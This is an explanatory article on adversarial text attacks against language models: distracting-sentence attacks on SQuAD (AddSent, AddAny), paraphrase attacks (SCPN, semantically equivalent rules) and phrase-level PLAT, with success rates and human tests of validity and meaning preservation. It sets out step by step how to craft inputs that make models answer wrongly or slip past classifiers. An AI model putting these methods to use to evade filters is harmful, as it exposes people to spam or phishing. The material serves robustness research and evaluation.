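# Targeted adversarial text attacks at word and sentence level, and human tests of whether the meaning survives

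## What a targeted attack on a text model is and what it must leave unchanged

An adversarial text attack edits or extends text so that a language model gives a wrong output, while a person still gives the right one. A spammer might reword a message until a filter lets it through, and a researcher might do the same to test how fragile the filter is. The idea comes from image recognition, where researchers found in 2013 that changing a picture too slightly for people to notice could make a neural network mislabel it. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, credit Robin Jia and Percy Liang with the first such attack on a neural network for text, in 2017.

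In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses beforehand which wrong output the model should produce. For example, if the attacker wants a furious restaurant review to be rated five stars, any other wrong rating counts as a failure.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes any attack as a search for a changed text that meets a goal for the model's output and satisfies constraints on what must stay the same, such as the meaning or the grammar. TextAttack, a software library that reimplements published attacks, adds a transformation, which generates possible changes (such as replacing a word with each of its synonyms), and a search method, which selects the next change to try.

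### From words to scores

A neural network computes with numbers, so text must first be turned into numbers. For example, BERT, a Google model that was the victim in many later attacks, splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 words and word fragments (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*). Each piece has its own learned list of numbers, called its word vector. Training tends to give similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, so the vectors for "cold" and "chilly" should be close. BERT adds information about each piece's position, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, where the vector at each position picks up information from the rest of the text.

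For classification, BERT multiplies one vector that represents the whole input by a table of learned weights with one row per class, which gives one score per class. These scores are the logits, which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) defines as the inputs to the softmax function. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total of these values, so the outputs are positive and add up to one.

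Suppose a model gives a complaint about cold soup the logits 3.1, 1.2, 0.4, −0.5 and −1.0 for one to five stars (the numbers are invented). Softmax turns them into probabilities of roughly 79%, 12%, 5%, 2% and 1%, so the model outputs one star.

In the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), a standard question-answering test built from Wikipedia, the answer to every question is a stretch of words in the accompanying passage. BERT gives each position in the passage two scores, one as the start of the answer and one as the end. The score of a candidate answer from position i to position j is start(i) + end(j), where j may not come before i, and the model outputs the candidate with the highest sum. Such a model can only return words that are in the passage. An attacker who wants it to return a particular false name must therefore get that name into the passage, which is one reason attacks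 on question answering often add a sentence.

### Any wrong output, or one in particular

An untargeted attack succeeds when the logit of any other class exceeds that of the correct class y, while a targeted attack succeeds only when the logit of the attacker's chosen class t exceeds all the others.

With two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks are equivalent because there is only one wrong class, and Zhang and colleagues treat them as equal for binary tasks. An attack that changes a film review's predicted label from "negative" to "positive" is therefore targeted only in the sense that any successful attack on that review would produce the same label.

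Targeted and untargeted attacks differ when a model chooses among five star ratings. In the cold-soup example, the two-star logit is 1.9 below the one-star logit, while the five-star logit is 4.1 below it and must also exceed the logits of three other wrong classes. An untargeted attack can stop at two stars, a mistake a human reader might also make. A targeted attack aimed at five stars has to move the prediction to the opposite end of the scale. T3, a method that attacks with both single words and whole sentences, is designed for this harder task.

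Most published attacks don't. Of the 18 attacks on classification that TextAttack lists in its main group, 15 are untargeted only and two can run either way. (The remaining one deletes words while keeping the model's prediction the same, which is a different goal altogether.)

The usual measure for both targeted and untargeted attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that produce the wrong output the attacker wants. Attackers normally start from texts that the model gets right, because an error that was already there isn't evidence that the attack worked. For question answering, researchers more often report exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference answer, and F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. A fall in these scores shows untargeted success. *T3* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2019) measures targeted success by comparing the model's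 answer with the planted false answer, so a high score means a strong attack.

The attack success rate includes no human judgement, so a procedure that replaced every bad review with a good one would score close to 100%. Researchers still judge attacks without readers. For example, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, compare attacks on text and images by five measures that don't require a person to read anything: success rate, transferability, number of queries, perplexity (how improbable the text is under a language model) and ability to get past defences.

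An attack's difficulty also depends on what the attacker can see. A white-box attacker has access to the model's internals, including its gradients, which show how to change each input number slightly to increase the model's error most. A black-box attacker can only submit texts and look at the outputs. One way around this limit is transfer, in which the attacker builds the text against a model that is open to inspection, sometimes one trained to imitate the closed model's answers, and then uses it on the closed model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, still uses white-box attacks, black-box attacks and transferability as headings in its taxonomy.

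### Why text is harder to attack than images

For images, the gradient is almost all an attacker needs. A well-known early method moves every pixel by the same tiny amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. The result is still an image, and to a person it looks the same as the original.

The same step fails on text. In the smaller version of BERT, each word vector has 768 numbers, and the vocabulary takes up only 30,000 points in that space. A small step away from "cold" lands on a vector that belongs to no word. *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models* (2018) calls this the biggest algorithmic challenge for attacks on text, because applying the gradient directly makes the input invalid.

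Attackers can still use the gradient to choose which words to swap. In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) use it to estimate how much putting each word in the vocabulary at each position in a sentence would damage a translation, then make the swap with the highest estimate. Without further constraints, this procedure doesn't take meaning into account. It turned the French "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?") into a sentence that begins with the word for "building". When they allowed only the ten nearest neighbours of the original word vector, the replacement was the word for "interrogate", which is related to asking why but is hardly a synonym. Other attacks, such as T3, change a continuous representation of a whole sentence and decode the result back into words. Still others, such as TextFooler (2019), try synonyms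 one after another without using gradients.

Finding a valid replacement word is not enough, because the change may alter what the text says. Readers also generally notice a changed word, whereas they don't notice a slightly brighter pixel. Changing one pixel can't turn a picture of a cat into one of a dog, but deleting a "not" can change the meaning of a sentence. Michel and colleagues give the example of "he's very adversarial" becoming "he's very friendly". A model that responds differently to the second sentence has not made a mistake.

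There is also no agreed way to measure how far apart two texts are. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) lists this and the gradient problem as two obstacles that discrete input creates. With images, an attacker can limit the numerical distance between the original and the altered version and be fairly confident that people will see no difference. Counting changed words is not a reliable way to tell whether a text has kept its meaning. "The soup was good" and "The soup was not good" differ by one word but mean opposite things, while a careful paraphrase may share almost no words with its original.

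### What the attack searches over, and where the change goes

Papers on text attacks commonly divide them into word-level and sentence-level attacks, but their definitions of sentence-level attacks differ. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019) describes them as adding crafted sentences to the input, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020) describes them in much the same way. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which tests language models that review scientific papers, a sentence-level attack rewrites the existing sentences in another style without adding anything.

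The confusion comes from using one label for two separate facts about an attack, the unit it searches over and where it changes the text. A word-level attack searches over individual words and can change each one separately, while a sentence-level attack rewords, generates or adds a whole sentence. An in-place edit alters the words of the original text, whereas an appended sentence is new text placed before or after the original, which stays unchanged.

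All four combinations are possible. The examples below are invented and have not been tested on a model. The original review reads "The soup was cold and the waiter ignored us", and the attacker wants the model to predict five stars.

| | In-place edit | Appended sentence |
|---|---|---|
| **Word-level** | The soup was *chilly* and the waiter ignored us. | The soup was cold and the waiter ignored us. *We parked on a splendid avenue.* |
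| **Sentence-level** | *Our waiter paid us no attention, and the soup reached us cold.* | The soup was cold and the waiter ignored us. *My sister swears by the bakery next door.* |

In the word-level appended case, the attacker began with a neutral sentence, "We parked on a quiet street", and swapped its words one at a time. In the sentence-level appended case, a program produced the whole sentence at once. A reader who saw only the finished reviews could see where the text was added but couldn't tell which case was which, because the unit (word or sentence) describes how the attacker found the text.

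Where the attacker changes the text also determines what can go wrong. Editing existing words may change the passage's meaning. An appended sentence leaves the original words intact but may contradict them, so Wang and colleagues require that an added sentence not contradict anything in the passage, especially the correct answer.

### Three standards and five human tests

People can judge an attacked text by at least three standards. Validity means people still give it the original label or answer. Meaning preservation means people who see both versions say the two mean the same thing. Naturalness means people take the text for ordinary human writing.

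A text can pass one of these and fail another. Changing the soup review to "The steak was burnt and the waiter ignored us" leaves a one-star review in normal English, so it is valid and natural, but it is about a different meal. Morris and colleagues use Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" changes the meaning, though the line still reads smoothly. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning, but a reader may well suspect that somebody has tampered with it.

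Meaning preservation is usually a stricter test than validity, since a text that keeps its meaning should normally keep its correct label. Morris and colleagues point out an exception: if the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" may keep the meaning but change the correct label. Meaning preservation is a poor standard for attacks that append sentences. Adding a harmless sentence about a bakery still slightly changes what a review says, so validity is the more sensible requirement.

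The attacker's goal determines which standard matters. A phishing email in odd English will put its victims on guard, even if it gets past the filter. Someone who downloads an illegally copied document may know that the uploader altered it to escape detection and not care, as long as the content is intact.

Researchers check these standards with five kinds of human test:

- **Relabel the text:** people classify the attacked text, and researchers compare their labels with the original one.
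- **Answer the question:** people read the attacked passage and answer the same question as the model.
- **Rate a pair for sameness of meaning:** people see the original and the attacked text together and mark on a scale how well the meaning survived.
- **Choose the better of two texts:** people see two attacked versions and pick the one with the better language.
- **Spot the altered text:** people say whether a text is human writing or the work of a computer, and sometimes also which words it changed.

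Asking people to label altered texts or answer questions about them tests validity. The baseline for both tasks is people's accuracy on unaltered texts, because they make mistakes on those too. When people are asked to spot altered texts, the baseline is chance, which is 50% if there are equal numbers of real and altered texts.

The rating test is the most sensitive to its wording, and a score of 3 means something different in each of the three studies described here. Morris and colleagues object to asking people how "similar" two texts are, because two sentences that differ by one word look similar even when that word reverses the meaning. They instead ask whether the changes preserve the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and require an average of at least 4. Michel and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 5 on which 4 means that the meaning is essentially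 equal but some expressions are unnatural, so the top of their scale also measures naturalness. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) offers four options from "no" to "yes".

Choosing the better of two texts also has a weakness, because it only ranks them and doesn't show whether either is well written. For example, a clumsy sentence easily wins against gibberish.

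## Adding a distracting sentence to a passage: AddSent and AddAny

In 2017 the best system on SQuAD scored 84.7 F1, close to the human score of 91.2. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, doubted that such systems understood what they read. A model can answer many SQuAD questions correctly by finding a phrase of the right type, such as a name for a "who" question, near words from the question. To test how much models relied on this shortcut, they added a sentence to each passage that shared many words with the question but didn't answer it.

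One of Jia and Liang's passages, about Super Bowl 50, mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38. The question was which quarterback was 38 in that earlier game, and a model called BiDAF Ensemble correctly answered "John Elway". They then added a sentence to the end of the passage: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The model changed its answer to "Jeff Dean", although the new sentence is about a different player, number and game.

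### Why they added text instead of rewording it

The closest equivalent of an attack on images would be to paraphrase the passage, since a paraphrase, like a slightly altered picture, should keep the same correct answer. But programs couldn't paraphrase reliably in 2017, because most edits to a sentence change its meaning at least a little. Jia and Liang instead changed the passage's meaning on purpose, but in a way that kept the correct answer the same. They turned an altered version of the question into a statement and added it to the end of the passage.

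Jia and Liang add the distracting sentence at the end of the passage, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. Readers expect a topic sentence at the beginning, and a sentence added in the middle might separate a pronoun from the name it refers to.

The added sentence also exposes overstability, in which a model's output stays the same even though the meaning of its input has changed. Image attacks instead exploit oversensitivity, in which a harmless change alters the output, as when invisible noise changes the label of a picture. Jia and Liang compare "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" with "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881". These sentences share most of their words but report different events, and an overstable model will use the second to answer a question about Tesla.

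To measure the damage, they define a model's adversarial accuracy as its average F1 score after the attack has altered every item:

Adv(f) = (1/n) × Σ v(A(p, q, a, f), f)

Here f is the model, n is the number of items, and p, q and a are the passage, question and correct answer. A is the attack, which returns an altered item, and v is the model's F1 score on that item. A takes f as an input because an attack may choose a different text for each model.

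### How AddSent and AddOneSent build a sentence

AddSent is a sentence-level attack that appends a distracting sentence to the passage. Jia and Liang explain its four steps using the example question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program alters the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and replaces names and numbers with a word that has a similar word vector and the same part of speech. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign", so the question now reads "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" If the program finds nothing to change, it leaves the passage alone.
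2. The program invents an answer of the same type as the correct one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types and picked one false answer for each in advance. People's names, for example, always give "Jeff Dean". The correct answer in this case is a proper noun that the software didn't recognise as the name of anything in particular, and the false answer for that type is "Central Park".
3. About 50 handwritten rules combine the altered question and the false answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
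4. Crowdworkers repair and filter the result. Five people edit the sentence independently, and three others remove any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer.

Up to five versions of the distracting sentence remain. AddSent, a black-box attack, tries each on the attacked model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

The first step keeps the passage valid, because a statement about NBC's foreign business can't contradict one about ABC's domestic business. The added sentences don't have to be plausible, and many aren't. One reads, "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters."

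AddOneSent uses the same approved sentences but picks one at random. It never queries the model, so every model receives the same text.

### How AddAny searches for ten words

AddAny gives up on grammar. It is a word-level attack that appends ten words and searches over them one at a time.

AddAny starts with ten words chosen at random from the 1,000 most frequent in a standard collection of English texts. It then goes through the ten positions in random order. At each position, it tries another 20 words from the list and every word of the question, keeping the other nine words fixed, and chooses the word that most reduces the model's performance. The search ends as soon as the model's top answer shares no words with the correct one. If this hasn't happened after three passes over the ten positions, AddAny starts four more random sequences and works on all five for up to three further passes.

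This can take up to 5,400 queries for a question with ten different words. Such a question gives 30 candidates per position, so each pass takes 300 queries. The first three passes need up to 900 queries and the rest up to 4,500.

AddAny also needs more information from the model than AddSent. Most single-word swaps don't change the model's top answer, so that answer alone would rarely show whether the search was making progress. AddAny instead uses the probability that the model gives to every possible answer, and minimises the expected F1 score under those probabilities. If a swap lowers the probability of the correct answer from 90% to 70%, for example, the model still answers correctly, but the drop shows that the swap helped.

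No step checks whether the ten words contradict the passage, but in practice they don't, because they are gibberish made largely of words from the question. Jia and Liang also ran a version called AddCommon, limited to common words, to see whether the question's words were essential.

### What happened to the models

Jia and Liang used 1,000 random questions from SQuAD's development set, because AddAny can need thousands of queries and a larger test would have been too slow. They developed the attacks on BiDAF and Match-LSTM, two neural network designs older than BERT. Each came as a single model and as an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several trained copies.

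| Attack | Text added to the passage | What the attacker needs from the model | Average F1 of the four models | F1 of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Nothing | 75.7 | 92.6 |
| AddOneSent | One approved sentence, at random | Nothing | 43.4 | 89.2 |
| AddSent | The most damaging of up to five approved sentences | Its answers | 31.3 | 79.5 |
| AddCommon | Ten common words | Probabilities, over thousands of queries | 46.1 | Not tested |
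| AddAny | Ten words, common or from the question | Probabilities, over thousands of queries | 6.7 | Not tested |

AddOneSent lowers scores almost three quarters as much as AddSent does, without using any knowledge of the model. Most of AddSent's effect therefore comes from the kind of sentence added, and a smaller part from choosing the version that the model handles worst. The AddCommon result is perhaps stranger, because adding ten everyday words with no deliberate connection to the question lowered the models' scores by about 30 points.

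Jia and Liang then ran AddSent on twelve more published models that they had not used while developing it. Across all sixteen models, the average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. A version of Mnemonic Reader scored highest under AddSent, at 46.6, down from 78.5 on the original passages.

These averages probably understate the effect of an added AddSent sentence, because they seem to include questions whose passages were never altered. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) counted 787 altered passages in the released AddOneSent data and 2,560 in the AddSent data. AddOneSent adds one sentence per question, so about 213 of the 1,000 questions seem never to have received an approved sentence. The other 787 had a little over three altered versions each, on average.

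When AddSent turned a model's correct answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer came from the added sentence in 96.6% of cases. Models were less likely to make this error when the question was short or shared a long phrase with the original passage. Of the questions that BiDAF Ensemble continued to answer correctly, 41.5% shared four consecutive words with the passage, against 21.0% of those it got wrong. Question length may matter because AddSent always changes at least one word of the question. In a short question, that may be enough to make the added sentence irrelevant, whereas a long question still has many words left to match. Both patterns are what one would expect from models that look for matching words.

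AddSent's sentences also worked on models they weren't chosen for. The sentences that lowered the single Match-LSTM model's score most also reduced the single BiDAF model's score to 40.3 F1, below the 45.7 it got with randomly chosen sentences. AddAny's word strings transferred less well. Those built against the single Match-LSTM model cut its score to 7.6, but the other three models still scored between 54.1 and 60.9. An attacker who can't see the target model's probabilities would therefore lose most of AddAny's advantage.

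AddSent and AddAny are untargeted, because neither guarantees a particular wrong answer. AddAny only pushes the model away from the correct answer. AddSent plants a false answer, but Jia and Liang judged the attack by the fall in F1, and a model can take other words from the added sentence. For the question "How does Kenya curb corruption?", crowdworkers approved the added sentence "Tanzania is curbing corruption", and the model answered "corruption". BiDAF also sometimes returned very long answers, because it predicts the start and end of an answer independently and the added sentence may attract only the end. Wang and colleagues later compared AddSent with T3, a targeted attack, by how often the model gave the planted answer.

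### What people answered

Jia and Liang gave each passage and question to three crowdworkers, who copied the answer out of the passage. Jia and Liang then took the majority answer, or a random one if all three disagreed. People scored 92.6 F1 on the original passages, 79.5 under AddSent and 89.2 under AddOneSent.

Much of the 13-point drop in the human score under AddSent comes from the scoring. AddSent counts only the worst result among up to five versions of a passage, and a different group of three people answered each version. People make occasional mistakes on any text, so adding groups raises the chance that at least one gets the question wrong. Suppose that each group independently has a 7% chance of getting a question wrong, whatever the passage says. With five groups, the chance that at least one gets it wrong is 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30%. With three, it is about 20%. The real effect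 is smaller because groups tend to get the same hard questions wrong, but the human score would have fallen even if the added sentences had distracted nobody.

AddOneSent avoids the problem because each question has only one version. People lost 3.4 points under it, while the four models lost about 32. People also made different mistakes from the models. When people switched from a right answer to a wrong one under AddSent, the wrong answer came from the added sentence in only 27.3% of cases.

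Jia and Liang also read 100 randomly chosen passages on which AddSent had made BiDAF Ensemble fail. In one, the added sentence arguably answered the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". Seven of the added sentences had small grammatical errors, including the one about hamsters. This is good evidence that the models' answers were really wrong, though it comes from two researchers who knew what they were looking for.

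They never showed AddAny's output to people because the search needs too many queries to run against a human, but they could have shown readers the word strings it had already found against a model. They did check 100 AddAny passages themselves and found none that contradicted the correct answer.

All of this concerns validity. Nobody asked the crowdworkers whether the passages looked like ordinary writing. AddAny's strings would surely fail such a test. AddSent's sentences passed a check for grammar, but a football fan would not recognize the name "Champ Bowl".

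### Whether later models still fail

An obvious defence is to train on attacked passages. Jia and Liang retrained the single BiDAF model on its usual data plus sentences from the first three steps of AddSent, leaving out the crowdworkers to save money. Its score under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4 F1, while its score on ordinary passages fell by less than one point. They then changed the attack by putting the sentence at the beginning of the passage and using new false answers, such as "Charles Babbage" in place of "Jeff Dean". The retrained model scored 39.2, hardly better than the 34.3 of a model without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject a few names it had seen in training.

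Better general training helped more. In *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2019) found that BERT scored 61.0 F1 under AddSent and 71.1 under AddOneSent. No model in the 2017 test had scored above 56.0 under AddOneSent. But BERT scored 91.4 on ordinary SQuAD, so the added sentences still lowered its score by about 20 to 30 points.

Yang and colleagues also tried a defence borrowed from work on images. During training, they shifted the word vectors slightly in the direction that most increased the model's error, and trained the model to answer correctly anyway. Together with some extra training data, this added 2.5 points under AddSent and 1.4 under AddOneSent, but it also added a point on ordinary passages, so the gap between ordinary and adversarial scores barely narrowed. One likely reason is that training a model to keep its answer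 when the input changes slightly should reduce oversensitivity, whereas AddSent exploits models that are already too insensitive to small changes.

By 2023 the gap between scores on ordinary and altered passages was much smaller. The best model that Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) on SQuAD scored 84.1 F1 under AddSent and 85.0 under AddOneSent, about nine points below its score on ordinary passages. These two scores are so close that the AddSent figure is probably an average over all versions of each passage, not a worst case. The AddOneSent figure is therefore safer to compare with earlier work.

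Models that answered from a prompt, without this extra training, did worse. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) reports tests on AddSentDiverse, a variant of the attack. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 78.6 to 55.7 F1, and its code-davinci-002 fell from 83.6 to 66.8.

Researchers still use AddSent in 2026, though on small models. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, tested ELECTRA-base, which has 110 million parameters. Its exact-match score was 85.5 on SQuAD and 68.9 on AddSent. After they trained it on a mixture that included AddSent passages, with extra training to distinguish names of the same type, it scored 89.9 on AddSent, within a point of its score on ordinary questions.

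There are two reasons to doubt that this solves the problem. One of Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh's breakdowns of the AddSent results covers 3,560 items, the 2,560 altered passages plus the 1,000 originals in the same file, and including the originals raises the score. AddSent also exists for only 1,000 questions, so the training and test passages probably overlap. They didn't repeat the check with new names and a new position, which the retrained BiDAF model failed in 2017.

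Tests on larger recent models have mostly used other changes to the text. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, replaced SQuAD passages with later versions of the same paragraphs from Wikipedia's edit history. No BERT-style model lost more than about 1.5% of its overall F1 score, far less than under AddSent, and the edits hardly affected people. But some of the edited passages that caused errors in these models also caused errors in large language models. Errors seemed to depend on where the edit was. The sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 71.5% of the cases where every model stayed correct, but in only 34.5% of those where at least one went wrong.

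The recent experiment most similar to AddSent appears in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026). They surrounded a problem with other problems and varied how closely these resembled it, testing five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Similar distractors lowered accuracy on mathematics problems, which later attacks on reasoning models also disrupt with irrelevant text. They did more harm on analogies, where each distractor suggested a rival rule. They did not do such harm when the model had to follow a chain of statements about named things, because the names in the question showed which chain was the right one. AddSent relies on models overlooking that kind of clue. In 75 of 100 BiDAF Ensemble failures that Jia and Liang examined, the added sentence differed from the question in a name.

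## Rewording the whole sentence: paraphrase attacks

Jia and Liang ruled out paraphrasing in 2017 because no program could do it reliably. Within a year, two research groups built paraphrase attacks using machine translation. Back-translation translates an English sentence into another language and then back into English. "The waiter ignored us" might come back from French as "The waiter paid no attention to us". Both attacks are sentence-level and in-place. A program writes new versions of the whole sentence, and the attacker looks for one that changes the model's output.

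### SCPN: a paraphrase in a chosen sentence structure

Back-translation tends to keep the structure of the original sentence and replace a few words. *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) introduces SCPN, a network designed to make bigger changes. It takes a sentence and a target structure and writes a paraphrase with that structure.

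The structure comes from a parse, a tree that shows how the words of a sentence group into phrases. The top two levels of the tree form a template, which for "She drove home" is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. Iyyer and colleagues trained SCPN on more than 50 million pairs of sentences made by back-translation from Czech. A parser had analysed both sentences in each pair, so the network could learn to turn the first sentence into the second when given the second's parse.

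The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker draws ten templates at random from the twenty most frequent ones in the training data.
2. A second network expands each template into a full parse. SCPN needs this because templates alone often led it to write short, formulaic sentences.
3. SCPN writes a paraphrase to fit each parse.
4. A filter removes paraphrases that share too few words with the original or score too low on an automatic measure of similarity.
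5. The attacked model classifies the rest. The attack succeeds if at least one of them turns a correct prediction into a wrong one.

The attacked models were LSTMs, an older type of neural network that reads a sentence word by word. One classified sentences from film reviews (the SST dataset) as positive or negative, and the other judged how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other (SICK). The review model correctly classified "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" but misclassified "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". SCPN's paraphrases caused errors on 41.8% of the SST examples and 33.8% of the SICK examples. Ten ordinary back-translations per sentence caused errors on about 20% of the examples in each dataset.

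To test validity, Iyyer and colleagues took 100 random successful attacks per method and task and asked three crowdworkers to choose the right label for each. The workers' choices matched the original label for 77.1% of SCPN's attacks on SST and 77.7% on SICK, compared with 68.1% and 81.0% for back-translation. Multiplying success by validity suggests that SCPN changed the model's prediction without changing the correct label for roughly 32% of SST examples, and back-translation for roughly 14%. There is no matching figure for unaltered sentences, so some of the 23% of mismatches for SCPN on SST may reflect ordinary disagreement about a film review's sentiment.

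Meaning preservation was a separate test, on paraphrases that nobody had selected for fooling a model. Three workers rated each of 100 pairs as a grammatical paraphrase, an ungrammatical one or no paraphrase at all. SCPN's sentences fell into the last group 18.3% of the time, even after the filter. (SCPN later became one of the fourteen attacks in Adversarial GLUE, a benchmark for which people filtered the attacked texts.)

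### From single paraphrases to replacement rules

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, approached paraphrases as a way of finding bugs. Their program translates a sentence into Portuguese and French and back, which gives a list of candidate paraphrases with probabilities. It scores each candidate x′ against the original x:

S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x))

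P(x′|x) is the probability that back-translation turns x into x′, and P(x|x) is the probability that it returns x unchanged. A sentence with many good paraphrases spreads its probability among them, so without dividing by P(x|x), each one would look worse than it is. The program submits the candidates to the black-box model under attack until the model's output changes or a candidate's score falls below 0.0008, a threshold derived from crowdworkers' judgements.

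A model that answers questions about photographs output "pink" for the question "What color is the tray?" Replacing "What" with "Which", or spelling "color" as "colour", changed its answer to "green". Ribeiro and colleagues call such a paraphrase a semantically equivalent adversary.

The program then generalises these paraphrases into search-and-replace rules. It isolates the words that changed, here "What → Which", and proposes variants that include a neighbouring word or its part of speech. The bare rule is too broad because it also produces "Which is he doing?", but "What + noun → Which + noun" usually works. The program keeps the rules it scores as preserving meaning at least 90% of the time, then repeatedly picks the one that adds the most new errors, so the final rules don't all expose the same weakness.

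| Rule | Attacked model | Example after the change | Change in output | Correct outputs that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What + noun → Which + noun | Questions about photographs | Which kind of floor is it? | Wood → marble | 3.9% |
| color → colour | Questions about photographs | What colour is the tray? | Pink → green | 2.2% |
| ? → ?? | BiDAF, on SQuAD-style questions | How long is the Rhine?? | 1,230 km → more than 1,050,000 | 3% |
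| movie → film | fastText, a simple sentiment classifier | Yeah, the film pretty much sucked. | Negative → positive | 2% |
| is → was | fastText | Ray Charles was legendary. | Positive → negative | 4% |

The first error is understandable because the photograph model's training data contained no questions beginning with "which". All five rules resemble word-level attacks, although the search that led to them generated whole sentences.

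For the human test, Ribeiro and colleagues took 100 questions about photographs and 100 review sentences that the models had got right. Three crowdworkers per item each had ten attempts to write a paraphrase that changed the model's output. At least ten other workers then rated how closely each paraphrase matched its original, from 1 (completely unrelated) to 5 (exactly the same meaning), and a median of 4 or more counted as equivalent. The program's best candidate changed the output and counted as equivalent in 36% of comparisons for questions and 26% for reviews, compared with 34% and 25% for the crowdworkers' paraphrases. When workers picked the closest match from the program's top five candidates, its rates rose to 45% and 33%. These rates are not directly comparable with SCPN's 77%, because they count every attempt, whereas the 77% covers only attacks that had already succeeded.

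In a further test, 26 people with graduate training in machine learning or language processing wrote their own rules and then reviewed 20 of the program's for each task. Their own rules made about 3% of correct outputs wrong, while the program's rules that they accepted did so for 14.2% of photograph questions and 10.9% of reviews. On average they accepted about nine of the 20 rules for questions and 17 for reviews. They may have been too lenient with the reviews, since at least 20 of the 26 accepted "is → was". Saying that Ray Charles *was* legendary, rather than that he *is*, preserves the sentiment and so passes as valid, but it slightly changes the meaning.

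### Why it is hard to aim a paraphrase

Neither attack is targeted. The film reviews have only two labels, so there is only one possible wrong answer. The photograph model chose among four answers, but Ribeiro and colleagues counted a change to any wrong answer as a success.

SCPN gives an attacker who wants one particular output at most ten rewrites per sentence, from templates chosen without regard to how the attacked model responds. If one rewrite almost produces the desired output, the attacker can't improve it by changing one more word, because another template gives a different sentence altogether. A word-level attacker has far more options. A ten-word sentence with four synonyms for each word has almost ten million versions (5¹⁰), and the attacker can approach the target one swap at a time.

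Suppose each of ten rewrites of the cold-soup review has a 5% chance of getting a wrong star rating and a 0.2% chance of getting five stars. If the chances are independent, the untargeted attack succeeds about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and the targeted attack about 2% of the time (1 − 0.998¹⁰).

### PLAT: rewording one phrase at a time

*Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation* (Lei, Cao and colleagues, 2022) presents PLAT, an attack that replaces phrases, a unit between the word and the sentence. PLAT uses a parser to find the phrases in a text, then hides each in turn to measure how much the target model's probability for the correct label falls. Starting with the phrase that causes the largest drop, it deletes the phrase and has BART, a language model trained to fill gaps, write up to 5,000 replacements that fit the surrounding text. PLAT keeps the replacement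 that most lowers that probability, then moves on to the next phrase until the target model's output changes.

Before that choice, a filter removes replacements that seem to change the true label. Lei and colleagues trained a language model to predict missing words separately for each class, for example for positive and for negative restaurant reviews. For a replacement b in a text x with the correct label y, they compute

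R = L(x, b, y) / max L(x, b, ỹ)

where L is the likelihood of the phrase under the model for a given class, and the maximum runs over all the other classes ỹ. PLAT discards any replacement with R below 1. In a complaint that the food "has really plummeted", an earlier attack called CLARE changed the last word to "soared". That phrase should be more likely in a positive review, so the filter should reject it. PLAT's own version was "has also somewhat plummeted".

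Against BERT, PLAT succeeded on 98.4% of Yelp restaurant reviews and 95.7% of news articles sorted into four topics. Its success depended heavily on the number of candidates per phrase, rising on Yelp from 38.8% with ten to 92.2% with 100 and 98.4% with 5,000. PLAT is also untargeted. An attacker with thousands of candidates could instead rank them by the probability the model assigns to a chosen label, though Lei and colleagues didn't try this.

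Sixty volunteers judged 100 successful Yelp attacks from each of three methods, PLAT, CLARE and MAYA, with six people judging each text. They saw the original beside the altered version, with the changes in bold. They answered the question "Do these modifications preserve the meaning of the REFERENCE TEXT?" and also said whether any change flipped the original sentiment. According to their answers, PLAT kept the original sentiment in 77.1% of cases, against 49.8% for CLARE and 53.5% for MAYA, but PLAT kept the meaning in only 39.8% of cases.

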